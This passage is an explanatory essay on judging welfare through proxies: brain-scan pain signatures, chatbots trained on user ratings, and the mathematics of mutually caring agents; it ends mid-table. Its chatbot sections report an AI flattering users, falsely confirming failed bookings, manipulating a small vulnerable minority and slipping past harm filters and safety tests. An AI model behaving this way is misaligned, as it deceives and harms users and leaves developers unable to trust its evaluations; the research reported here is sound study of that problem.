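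Doctors could ask a covertly aware patient about pain, and the patient could answer by imagining one activity for "yes" and another for "no". Hawkins cautions that fatigue and wandering attention severely limit such conversations. Even when the method works, it lets only a few patients report what they feel, and doctors still have to guess about the rest.

### A brain signature of heat pain

Other researchers look for pain itself in brain activity. Wager, Atlas and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain*, scanned 114 healthy volunteers in four experiments while a device warmed or painfully heated their forearms. In the first experiment, 20 people rated each stimulus, and an algorithm learned a weight *w* for the activity *x* at each point in a set of brain regions. The predicted pain is the weighted sum

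predicted pain = Σ *wᵢ* × *xᵢ*

For people whose scans the algorithm had not used, the prediction was off by about one point on a nine-point scale.

The researchers counted any score above a chosen threshold as pain. Sensitivity is the share of painful cases that the test detects, and specificity is the share of painless cases that it correctly identifies as painless. Both were 95% in the first experiment, but the researchers had picked the threshold that worked best on those same data. When they applied that threshold to 40 new people, sensitivity was 85% and specificity was 78%.

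Those 40 people had all recently been through a painful breakup. Looking at a photograph of the former partner activates many of the same brain regions as heat does, yet the signature stayed below the threshold for 73% of them. In another experiment, the strong opioid remifentanil reduced the response to heat by about half.

### What a positive scan is worth

Suppose a doctor could use this test on a patient who cannot communicate. (She can't yet, because nobody has validated it for clinical pain.) The calculation below borrows the 85% and 78% from healthy volunteers and assumes two base rates, meaning the share of similar patients who are in pain. If the base rate is 10%, the probability of pain after a positive scan is

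0.85 × 0.10 / (0.85 × 0.10 + 0.22 × 0.90) = 0.085 / 0.283 = 0.30

| Assumed base rate | After a positive scan | After a negative scan |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 2% |
| 50% | 79% | 16% |

At the lower base rate, most positive scans come from patients who are not in pain, because those patients far outnumber the ones who are. At the higher rate, about one in six patients with a negative scan is in pain.

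Whether the scan should change the patient's treatment depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose that leaving pain untreated is ten times as bad as giving an unnecessary dose of a painkiller, and that the painkiller always works. The doctor should then treat any patient whose probability of pain is above 1/11, or about 9%. If the base rate is 50%, the doctor should treat the patient whatever the scan shows. If it is 10%, a negative scan would lower the probability below 9%, and the doctor should withhold a drug the patient probably doesn't need.

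Hawkins reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. She argues that doctors should strongly consider pain relief for all patients with disorders of consciousness, including those who fail the awareness tests, but should weigh it against the patient's alertness and rehabilitation and review the decision over time.

### Other sensations and other kinds of pain

The calculation assumes that the signature's specificity stays at 78%, but patients have other sensations besides warmth. In *Investigating the specificity of the neurologic pain signature* (Harrison, Hayen and colleagues, 2021), volunteers breathed against a resistance and, in a separate task, tapped their fingers against their thumbs. The signature responded to breathlessness, the expectation of breathlessness, and finger tapping. The experiments included no painful stimulus, so they don't show how these responses compare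 with a response to pain. If such sensations reduced the specificity to 50%, a positive scan at a base rate of 10% would mean only a 16% chance of pain. A patient struggling against a ventilator is also suffering, but she may need more air rather than a higher dose of morphine.

The signature carries over better to pain in other parts of the body. In *Common and distinct neural representations of aversive somatic and visceral stimulation*, it picked out the unpleasant condition with 87–100% accuracy when researchers stimulated volunteers' stomach, rectum or oesophagus. These were forced-choice tests, which compare two scans of the same person to identify the worse condition, so differences between people's brains and rating habits don't matter. But a doctor with two scans of a patient who cannot report would learn only which moment was probably worse, and both could be agonising.

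### Differences between people and changes within one

Judging one person by a standard learned from others is harder. *A Replicable and Generalizable Neuroimaging‐Based Indicator of Pain Sensitivity Across Individuals* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used six fMRI datasets covering 1,046 people. In one comparison, 399 people received laser pulses of identical energy, and their average pain ratings ranged from 0.8 to 9.9 out of 10. A new model trained on fMRI data from half of these people explained 24% of the variation in the other half's ratings.

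The new model also predicted sensitivity to pressure and contact heat, though less well. It worked for patients with lasting nerve pain after shingles, but that dataset had only 36 participants, some of them healthy. Wager's signature failed in some of the datasets, particularly those with older people and chronic pain patients, who are more like the patients a hospital would want to test.

All these people were rating a brief stimulus. Long-lasting pain without an obvious stimulus has proved harder to detect. *Biological markers and psychosocial factors predict chronic pain conditions* reports signatures, based on connections between brain regions, for fibromyalgia and similar conditions. Such a signature would score a person with the condition higher than a person without it about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *Decoding chronic pain*, a 2026 review, still describes the evidence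 linking brain scans to the intensity of chronic pain as exploratory.

EEG may be better at following changes within one person. In *Neural encoding of pain is robust within but unstable between individuals*, Tiemann, Bott and colleagues (2026) gave 161 people in Munich painful laser pulses in two sessions about a month apart. They looked for brain responses that predicted pain ratings beyond what pulse strength explained, and tested their findings on 111 people in Beijing.

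The pattern that tracked changes in a person's ratings from pulse to pulse worked in both cities, though it explained only about 7–13% of the variation. The pattern that separated people with high ratings from people with low ones still worked in Munich a month later but explained almost none of the variation in Beijing. The Beijing participants were younger and received fewer pulses, which may be part of the reason. Zhang's fMRI results suggest that differences between people are reflected in brain activity, but their model's performance stabilized only with about 150 participants.

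A monitor based on these findings might detect that a silent patient's pain had risen since yesterday. But it would measure the rise relative to her own average, and without any reports from her, nobody would know whether that average was mild discomfort or severe pain.

### Reading faces and behaviour

Scanners are expensive and can't monitor patients all day, so much everyday pain assessment relies on behaviour. A program that assesses pain from a face learns from videos labelled with people's own ratings or those of observers. Its error rate applies only to people who can move their faces. If a patient is completely paralysed, the program will detect none of her pain, so a result of "no pain" should not change the doctor's estimate.

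Bodien and colleagues studied awareness rather than suffering, but their results suggest how much a bedside examination can miss. Of the 103 patients who responded on fMRI or EEG, 60 (58%) had shown no response to commands at the bedside. That percentage depends on the mix of patients and would be lower in a group with milder injuries. Behaviour can also suggest suffering where there is none. Patients in a vegetative state may grimace or cry, which many doctors regard as a reflex.

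Machine learning doesn't remove such errors. *Survey on Pain Detection Using Machine Learning Models* describes a program that used brain scans to distinguish patients with chronic low back pain from healthy volunteers. It was 79.3% accurate, so it misclassified about one person in five. The program only had to identify who had the diagnosis, not how much pain each person was in at that moment.

Faces and brain scans also seem to provide different information. *A distributed brain response predicting the facial expression of acute nociceptive pain* reports that the existing brain signatures could not predict the facial expressions of healthy volunteers exposed to painful heat. The researchers had to train a new signature, which had little or no overlap with the others. This may be because a grimace communicates pain to other people, which is different from registering it.

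### Calibrated against what people say

All these pain measures depend on self-report. Wager and colleagues chose the weights in their signature to match what volunteers said they felt, and the later studies also scored their models against ratings. *Jaw muscle and joint psychophysics*, a review of research on facial pain, calls it meaningless to interpret neural signatures without the subjects' ratings. Harrison and colleagues, who include Wager, write that such signatures measure brain processes linked to pain, not pain itself, which is a subjective experience.

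The measures therefore have the same flaws as the ratings. When one person rates a laser pulse 0.8 and another rates an identical pulse 9.9, they may feel very different things or may use the scale differently. If everyone understated their pain by two points, a signature trained on their ratings would do the same, but would look accurate when checked against those ratings.

When a signature and a report conflict, the validation studies can't show which is right. Placebos often reduce the pain people report, but *The neurologic pain signature responds to nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory treatment vs placebo* found that the signature did not respond to a placebo in patients with arthritic knees. The placebo may have changed only what people said, or it may have relieved their pain through brain processes that the signature doesn't include. The same paper says that such measures are not intended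 to replace pain reports.

Brain activity is also harder to interpret in patients who can't report pain, because researchers matched it to ratings from people who could. An injured brain might produce pain in an unusual way, and Wager and colleagues acknowledge that their signature could not rule this out. A reporter trained only on cases that people can check has the same weakness. *Inferring pain experience in infants using quantitative whole-brain functional MRI signatures* notes that infants' brains respond to painful stimuli much as adults' do, but with more activity on both sides and in some additional regions. Researchers can't check whether those differences affect what infants feel, because infants can't report it.

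### Several lines of evidence

A measure calibrated against self-report can still improve on self-report. If one volunteer understates her pain and another exaggerates, a signature fitted to many people will follow what their ratings have in common. It could then be a better guide to a stoical person's pain than her own rating. This corrects only errors that differ from person to person, so the signature will reproduce any error that everybody shares.

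Finding a shared mistake requires evidence that doesn't come from ratings, such as the temperature of the heating device, the extent of an injury or the effect of a drug. Wager and colleagues gave volunteers remifentanil twice, once openly and once while telling them that they were receiving no drug. The signature fell by the same amount both times. If it had merely tracked what people expected to feel, it should have fallen less when they didn't know about the drug. (Part of the reason for believing that remifentanil relieves pain, though, is that people say it does.)

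Combining evidence also makes predictions more accurate. Zhang and colleagues explained 24% of the variation in ratings with brain scans and 12% with behavioural measures, such as other sensory tests and questionnaires about fear of pain. The two together explained 36%, so they overlapped very little. The uncertainty is still large, because the combined model would reduce the typical error for one person only from about 1.7 points out of 10 to about 1.4.

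A second test could also help the doctor with the silent patient. After a positive scan at a base rate of 10%, the probability of pain was 30%. If a face-reading program with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 80% (invented figures) also indicates pain, and the two tests make their errors independently, the probability rises to 60%. But if breathlessness sets off both tests, the second positive result raises the probability much less. These error rates would also be unreliable if an AI were rewarded for lowering the scores.

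Agreement between many measures is good evidence that they have a common cause, but not that the patient feels pain. Suppose one theory holds that activity below the cortex is enough for pain, while another holds that the cortex must take part. For a patient whose cortex no longer works, the two theories may predict the same scans, grimaces and drug responses, and differ only on whether she suffers. More measurements of those kinds would not show which theory is right, but the doctor still has to decide whether to give a painkiller. Given the harms assumed earlier, a doctor who thinks there is a 20% chance that the first theory is right, and therefore that the patient is in pain, should give it.

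## Chatbots trained on signs of user satisfaction

The studies of pain scans involved no AI that was rewarded for a low score. Chatbots, which hundreds of millions of people use, show what can happen when an AI is rewarded for its score. Their developers train them partly on signs that users are satisfied, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button.

### How a thumbs-up becomes a reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT, its chatbot. Developers start with a language model that has learned to predict text and teach it to imitate good answers. Reinforcement learning follows. The model responds to a prompt, several reward signals rate the response, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely. One signal may track whether answers are correct, another whether they are safe, and another whether users like them. In simplified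 form,

reward = Σ *wₖ* × *rₖ*

where *rₖ* is the score from signal *k* and *wₖ* is the weight that the developers give it.

Suppose Alice tells a chatbot that she wants to give up physiotherapy because it hurts. In this invented example, a frank answer scores 0.8 on the developers' main signal and 0.4 on users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, while an answer that praises her decision scores 0.6 on the main signal and 0.9 on the ratings. If training uses a weighted average of the two scores, it favours praise once the user ratings have a weight above about 0.29. Neither signal measures how Alice gets on without physiotherapy.

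### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI responded on 27 April by changing the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

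The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It calls this an early assessment and does not report removing the changes one at a time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the new signal contributed. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher whose reaction appears in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought it was risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

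OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users before the release. It looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers shown side by side, and how much they used the model. The users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and relied on the users' responses. The trial could hardly have exposed the problem, because it counted the same clicks that the update had trained the model to win.

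User feedback in a broader sense did help expose the problem, since OpenAI was watching it, among other things, that weekend. But OpenAI did not measure whether the update left anyone worse off. The episode shows that a model can please users in a test and still behave in ways its developers consider harmful.

### Training on simulated users

A few months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the same incentive under controlled conditions in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their test conversations. Other language models played the users and rated each conversation good or bad. The researchers retrained the chatbot on these ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process until the ratings stopped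 rising.

In the conversations, users talked about personal problems as if to a therapist, asked for help with a booking, asked whether to try something harmful, or raised political questions. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging users' self-destructive plans, leaving out the drawbacks of harmful choices and agreeing with extreme political views.

In the booking conversations, the booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see this and gave bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned an error. The chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip. Unlike an agent with a delusion box, which falsifies its own observations, the chatbot falsified the user's. The false confirmation is a clear case of tampering, because it raised the rating without getting the user a ticket.

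Not everybody would reward a therapist for encouraging bad habits, so Williams and colleagues ran the therapy conversations again with a mixed population. Most users gave such encouragement low ratings, but a minority, whose background notes suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, gave it high ones. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the notes didn't mention gullibility, as long as something else in the notes distinguished the two groups.

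A calculation with invented ratings shows why 2% can be enough. Suppose most users rate frank advice 0.8 and encouragement 0.1, while the vulnerable users rate frank advice 0.3 and encouragement 0.9.

| What the chatbot does | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone frank advice | 0.790 |
| Encourages everyone | 0.116 |
| Encourages only the vulnerable users | 0.802 |

If the chatbot can recognise members of the vulnerable group, the best policy treats the two groups differently, however small the vulnerable group is. The average rises by only 0.012, so a developer who watches the average would see a slight improvement and nothing alarming.

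This matters for an AI that looks after one person, because the more it knows about Alice, the better it can work out both what helps her and what she will reward. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to exploit in this way because the model usually knows nothing about them. OpenAI noticed that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made its flattery worse, but OpenAI had no evidence that memory does so broadly.

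### Remedies that failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training into every round. Even when safety examples made up 75% of the data, the harmful behaviour fell only a little. But the model scored better on safety tests, which made the harmful behaviour harder to notice.

They also used a second, stronger language model to judge each conversation, and removed the ones it rated harmful before training. They tried several versions of this filter, including one with a written list of principles and one that graded harm from 1 to 5. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked reliably. In the therapy and political conversations, the judge flagged most of the bad behaviour, but the chatbot still learned it from borderline cases that passed the filter. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot steered more users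 away from booking instead. That is harder to detect, because users who have lost interest in a trip don't later discover that they have no ticket.

Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to detect this behavior. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model's scores were no different from the original model's. The tests included no users like those the model had learned to exploit.

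When the researchers also let the model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, and this model had been rewarded only for ratings, never for anyone's wellbeing. The words "her wellbeing" in an AI's reasoning are therefore weak evidence that its goal refers to her wellbeing.

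The main weakness of the experiment is that the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues had told the simulations whom to reward and for what. The experiment therefore tested what training does if some people give ratings like these, but it didn't measure how many people do. Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, which are also small by current standards. Around the same time, Wen and colleagues used human raters and found that training on their judgments could teach a model to convince people of wrong answers. A milder form of the problem has since appeared in the GPT-4o update, which real people were using.

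### Do people prefer answers that flatter them?

The simulated users would be unrealistic if real people disliked flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They first gave eleven leading models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that every poster was in the wrong, but the models told them they were not at fault in 51% of cases, on average.

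In an experiment, 800 people then discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had set up one version to endorse users' actions about as often as commercial models do, and another version not to. Compared with people who talked to the second version, those who talked to the flattering one

- felt 25% more strongly that they had been in the right
- were 10% less willing to apologise or do something else to repair the relationship
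- rated the chatbot's answers 9% higher
- trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published a version in *Science* under the same title. It covers three experiments with 2,405 participants and reports that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

These experiments show that training on ratings would favour flattery with real people too. They provide less evidence about welfare. An apology may benefit the other person more than the one who makes it, and the researchers asked about intentions straight after the conversation but did not ask what later happened to the relationship.

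### Four weeks of conversations

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a longer trial that did measure how people were faring. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to nine conditions for four weeks. Each condition paired text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The trial measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

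They detected no significant effect of the conditions on any of these. The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported such effects, but the revised version does not support them. People who chose to use the chatbot more did have worse outcomes. Heavy use may harm people, or people who are already struggling may use chatbots more. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations, because people chose how much to talk. It also had no group that went without a chatbot.

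In a companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analyzed more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges. If chatbots affect people's emotional lives, the effects may be concentrated in a minority of users and might not show up in averages.

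Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) ran a larger trial with the missing comparison group, reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* They asked half of a large sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual. The first group ended up lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the second, and ate more dinners alone. Because participants were assigned to the groups at random, these differences can't be due to lonely people seeking out chatbots.

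*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that the group that talked to chatbots every day rated its AI conversations as more pleasant than the comparison group did. The researchers had anticipated a split of this kind. Their plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), written beforehand, proposed asking how much money people would want to give up AI for a week, and noted that this amount might rise even if wellbeing did not.

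This trial is the closest anyone has come to comparing people's ratings of a chatbot with how they fared afterwards, but its averages don't show that the people who enjoyed the conversations were the ones who became lonelier. The effects could also be small, since the researchers planned a trial large enough to detect very small ones. And thinking about personal problems every day might lower people's mood even without a chatbot.

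*Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* describes a smaller study with comparison groups, which followed 296 first-semester students for two weeks. Some texted every day with a supportive chatbot, some with a fellow student they didn't know, and some wrote a one-sentence journal entry. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that students were in a less negative mood after chatting with the bot than after writing in the journal. After two weeks, though, only those who had texted another student were less lonely. The chatbot's immediate benefit didn't last, which differs from the French result, where people ended up worse off.

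Other researchers have found that chatbots do help. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, had people talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?*, people felt significantly less lonely afterwards, the effect was about as large as that of talking to a person, and it reappeared when people did this every day for a week. These findings may be compatible with the French ones, since someone could feel less lonely after each conversation and still see her friends less over a month. The studies also used different chatbots, and the one in the Wharton study worked best when its instructions made it friendly and empathetic.

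### A test of proxies

None of these studies covers the whole process, from training a model to its effect on people's welfare. Williams and colleagues trained a model on ratings from simulated users, who had no welfare to measure. OpenAI trained a model partly on real people's ratings but didn't report how those people fared. The French and Canadian researchers measured how people fared but didn't train the chatbots. Together, the studies make it very plausible that training on ratings can raise the ratings while leaving people no better off, or worse off, but they don't show how often this happens.

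They also don't test a utility function that refers to what a person feels. OpenAI's reward was a combination of signals, and the simulations rewarded a thumbs-up. Both are proxies, so these results can't show whether anyone could build an agent whose goal was Alice's welfare. But they show that designers couldn't give an agent that goal just by rewarding satisfaction and trusting the model to work out what satisfaction stands for.

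### Would longer-term signals help?

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would change its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This would solve part of the problem. Williams and colleagues list short-sightedness as one reason people give misleading ratings, since the harm from bad advice may appear only later. A user who learns at the airport that he has no ticket would correct his rating if asked again.

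The benefit depends on which long-term signal the developers choose. Return visits are the easiest to collect, but Cheng and colleagues found that flattery made people more inclined to come back. Loneliness may also bring people back. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that lonely people were more likely to turn to chatbots for company, which may have made them lonelier over time. If so, a chatbot rewarded for return visits would receive more reward when Alice lost touch with her friends.

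The student study offers some evidence to the contrary. When it ended, the students who had been texting another person were the most likely to continue, and they were the only ones whose loneliness had fallen. What students kept doing after two weeks was a better guide to what reduced loneliness than how they felt after a chat. The guide was imperfect, because students were more likely to keep using the chatbot than the journal, although neither had made them less lonely.

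Developers could instead ask people about their loneliness or life satisfaction a month later. In the French trial, those answers would have counted against the daily conversations, whereas the conversations' pleasantness ratings would not have. But a monthly answer is hard to train on because it wouldn't show which messages had helped, and participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial exchanged about 300 messages each.

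Monthly answers are more useful for comparing two versions of a model before a release. Fréget and colleagues calculated that 8,000 people would give them an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.06 standard deviations (a common measure of how much people differ). If a new model lowered wellbeing by 0.5 standard deviations in 2% of its users and didn't affect the rest, the average effect would be only 0.01 standard deviations. Detecting an effect a sixth as large takes 36 times as many people, or 288,000. A company with 500 million weekly users, as OpenAI had in April 2025, could run such a test, but a hospital whose AI serves only Alice could not.

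A system that optimised the monthly answer would also have a reason to influence it. Alice might say she was satisfied because she was doing well, or because the AI had persuaded her to expect less. Williams and colleagues note that some researchers expect manipulation to be worse when an AI plans further ahead. They tried training over up to 10 steps and saw no clear increase in harm, but the training was too unstable to settle the question. Dinners alone and meetings with friends would be harder to influence than a satisfaction score, since the AI would have to change what Alice did, not just how she described it. But these behaviours are a worse measure of what she feels, because some people are happy to eat alone.

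## Two agents that care about each other: specifying outcomes both want

The problem changes when two agents care about each other. A chatbot trained on Alice's ratings needs nothing else from her, and nobody expects her to care how it is doing. But suppose Alice leaves hospital and moves in with her sister Beth. Each cares about the other, neither has the other's source code, and they have to agree on plans. Two AIs that looked after each other would be in the same position.

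An outcome is mutually desirable if both agents rank it above the alternative. Whether an outcome qualifies depends on what each agent's concern refers to. For example, Beth wants to join a winter climbing expedition, even though she will be cold and miserable for most of it. Her messages home will be cheerful. Compared with Beth staying at home, the expedition raises Alice's own welfare by 0.2, because Alice gets the house to herself. It lowers how good Beth feels by 1, but raises Beth's utility by 2 and the cheerfulness of her messages by 1. Alice gives her concern for Beth a weight of 0.5.

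| What Alice's concern refers to | Alice's score for the expedition | Do both sisters want it? |
|---|---|---|
| What Beth feels | 0.2 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.3 | No |
| Beth's utility | 0.2 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.2 | Yes |
| Beth's messages | 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7 | Yes |

If Alice cared only about Beth's messages, she would be just as happy as long as Beth kept writing cheerfully, even if Beth had broken her leg on the expedition.

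### Caring about someone who cares about you

If Alice cares about Beth's utility and Beth cares about Alice's, each utility function refers to the other. Let *a* be how well things go for Alice, leaving Beth out of it, and let *b* be the same for Beth. With weights α and β,

U_A = *a* + αU_B

U_B = *b* + βU_A

GuySrinivasan, in *Taking into account another's preferences*, works through these equations, though he isn't sure that people's preferences really divide into a part about themselves and a part about others. Substituting the second equation into the first gives U_A = *a* + αb + αβU_A, and therefore

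U_A = (*a* + αb) / (1 − αβ)

If *a* is 2, *b* is 1 and both weights are 0.5, Alice's utility is 2.5 / 0.75 = 3.33 and Beth's is 2 / 0.75 = 2.67. Alice's utility is the sum of the infinite series 2.5 + 0.625 + 0.156 + …, because she is pleased about how things are going, pleased that Beth is pleased about it, and so on.

The series adds up to a finite number only if αβ is below 1. With both weights at 2, the formula gives utilities of −1.33 for Alice and −1.67 for Beth, which make no sense because any improvement in either sister's life would lower both utilities. With both weights at exactly 1, if two lovers cared only about each other's utility, the equations would hold whether both had a utility of 5 or both had −40.

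Weights this large can also stop a couple from making decisions. If one slice of cake is left and each sister values the other's pleasure at twice her own, each will insist that the other eat it. Such a standoff is possible only when αβ is above 1, but a product above 1 doesn't always cause one. A reader considered a couple with weights of 1,000 and 0.01. They agree on almost everything, because both want what the less caring partner wants.

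When αβ is below 1, dividing by 1 − αβ multiplies all of Alice's scores by the same positive number, so her ranking of outcomes stays the same. She would make the same choices if her concern for Beth covered only *b* and not Beth's concern for her. This holds as long as the weights are fixed. If an outcome could raise β from 0.5 to 0.8, Alice's utility would rise from 3.33 to 4.17 with no change in how either sister's own life was going. An agent that cares about another's full utility therefore has a reason to make the other care more about it. (If *a* + αb were negative, it would have a reason to make the other care less.) A designer could avoid this by making the agent's concern refer to *b* alone.

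### Three people

With a third person, the choice between caring about *b* and caring about U_B makes a difference even when the weights are fixed. Suppose the sisters have a brother, Carl. Alice gives Beth's utility and Carl's utility a weight of 0.3 each. Beth gives Carl's a weight of 0.5, and Carl gives Beth's a weight of 0.2. Neither of them cares about Alice. Solving the three equations gives

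U_A = *a* + 0.4*b* + 0.5*c*

where *c* is how well things go for Carl. Alice set out to care about them equally, but Carl counts for more because Beth is so fond of him. If Alice can give Beth a benefit of 1 or Carl a benefit of 0.9, she now chooses Carl. Had she cared only about *b* and *c*, she would have chosen Beth.

Bergstrom's *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions* (1999) studies when a system like this gives each person a single, well-defined utility function over who gets what. He shows that well-behaved systems can be analysed with dominant-diagonal matrices, which are tables of numbers whose diagonal entries outweigh the rest. In the simplest version, the condition is that each person's weights on everybody else add up to less than 1. Alice's add up to 0.6, Beth's to 0.5 and Carl's to 0.2, so their system meets this condition. Bergstrom extends the theory to infinitely many people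 to analyse generations that care about one another. For example, if each generation gives the next one's utility a weight of 0.5, a woman who cares directly only about her daughter still indirectly gives her granddaughter a weight of 0.25.

People disagree about whether an agent should count other people's concern for others. Suppose four of five siblings give each other sibling's utility a weight of 0.1, while the eldest gives each a weight of 0.2. Solving the equations shows that for every 1 a younger sibling gives her own welfare, she gives 0.149 to the eldest's and 0.162 to that of each other younger sibling. The most generous sibling's welfare counts least and a completely selfish sibling's would count most, so an agent could gain by hiding how much it cared.

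Some people conclude that an agent should count another agent's preferences only where they concern that other agent. Others reply that the result is correct, because the eldest does gain more when somebody helps the other four, and a person who cares about his preferences should also care about his preference that they be helped. On this view, the bad incentive is a reason to adopt a better strategy for dealing with others, not a different utility function.

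### What does a weight of 0.5 mean?

All these calculations assume that Alice's welfare and Beth's are measured in the same units. Suppose one plan gives *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, and another gives *a* = 1.2 and *b* = 2. If Alice gives Beth's welfare a weight of 0.5, she scores the plans at 2.5 and 2.2 and chooses the first. Doubling every number in Beth's utility function doesn't change Beth's preferences, but it changes the scores to 3 and 3.2, so Alice chooses the second.

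Dziewulski and Woźny (2026) make the same point in *On pure altruism* and try to define altruism without such numbers. They describe a person, the "parent", by a rule that turns the preferences of someone else, the "descendant", into the preferences the parent acts on. A conformist parent adopts the descendant's preferences, and an egocentric parent ignores them. Many rules also have core preferences, which the parent follows whenever the descendant is indifferent.

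One parent is more altruistic than another if the descendant would always prefer the first parent's choices, whatever the descendant wanted. A parent is an altruist if she is more altruistic than someone who has the same core preferences and always follows them. Dziewulski and Woźny prove that a parent is an altruist if and only if she obeys the Pareto principle, which means that when her core preferences and the descendant's preferences agree, she does what they both favour.

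This definition needs no common scale, but it assumes that the parent knows exactly what the descendant prefers. It also covers concern in only one direction, and Dziewulski and Woźny leave the two-sided case for future work. That case is harder because if both people are conformists, neither has preferences for the other to adopt. GuySrinivasan describes a couple with this problem, where each wants to do whatever the other wants.

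### Combining two utility functions

The Pareto principle doesn't settle cases where the sisters' preferences conflict. For those, they could write a joint utility function. The economist John Harsanyi proved that if a group's choices satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and the group prefers any change that helps someone and harms no one, then it acts as if it maximizes a weighted sum of its members' utilities. His theorem doesn't determine the weights.

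One way to weight two people's utilities is to rescale them so that each person's worst option scores 0 and her best scores 1. This rewards exaggeration. Suppose Alice's true scores for dinner are 1 for burgers, 0.8 for Italian and 0 for sandwiches, while Beth's are 0.5, 1 and 0. Italian wins by 1.8 to 1.5. If Alice claims that she hates Italian food as much as sandwiches, burgers win by 1.5 to 1.

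Rescaling each person's scores by how widely they vary is supposed to discourage exaggeration, because pushing scores to the extremes increases the variation. There is an argument that this makes honesty the best policy if everyone agrees on how probable each option is. But Alice's lie still gets her the burgers if she already knows what Beth has said and the calculation treats the three dinners as equally probable.

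Caring about Beth removes Alice's temptation to lie. If Alice gives Beth's enjoyment a weight of 0.5, her own score is 1.25 for burgers and 1.3 for Italian, so she prefers Italian. If each sister gave the other's own welfare a weight of 1, they would rank all outcomes identically, and neither could gain by deceiving the other about her preferences. At lower weights, they would still have some conflicts and some reasons to exaggerate.

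The sisters could also bargain. Suppose they have $100 to divide and will lose it if they can't agree. John Nash's solution maximizes the product of what each gains compared with no agreement, so they get $50 each. Claiming to value money more wouldn't change the split, because doubling one person's utilities doubles every product. But a threat can increase a sister's share. If Beth could destroy $2,000 of Alice's savings whenever talks failed, without losing anything herself, keeping those savings would count as a gain for Alice, and Beth would get the whole $100.

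Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed giving each person the same fraction of the most she could receive. If there is $200 to share, and Alice could receive at most $100 while Beth could receive all of it, Alice gets $67 and Beth gets $133. Nash's solution would give them $100 each.

An outcome that everyone wants can still lower their total welfare. *A gentle primer on caring, including in strange senses, with applications* gives the example of two parents considering an expensive toy for their child. The toy would raise the child's welfare by 10, and paying for it would lower each parent's by 9. Each parent values the child's welfare as much as their own but doesn't care about the other parent, so each scores the purchase at 10 − 9 = 1. All three want the toy, but buying it would lower their combined welfare by 8, because each parent counts the child's gain but not the other parent's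 loss.

This can't happen to Alice and Beth on their own. The same essay points out that any deal two people both favour raises their combined welfare, provided it affects nobody else and neither cares more about the other than about herself. This assumes that they know how the deal will affect them.

### Agreeing on a false report

Somebody has to look after Alice during the day. The sisters can pay a visiting nurse, or Beth can give up her job and do it herself. Beth says she would love to, but she would actually be lonely and bored. The table uses weights of 0.5 in both directions.

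| Plan | Alice's own welfare | Beth's own welfare | What Beth reports | Utilities of Alice and Beth by the report | Actual utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visiting nurse | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 and 2.00 | 2.00 and 2.00 |
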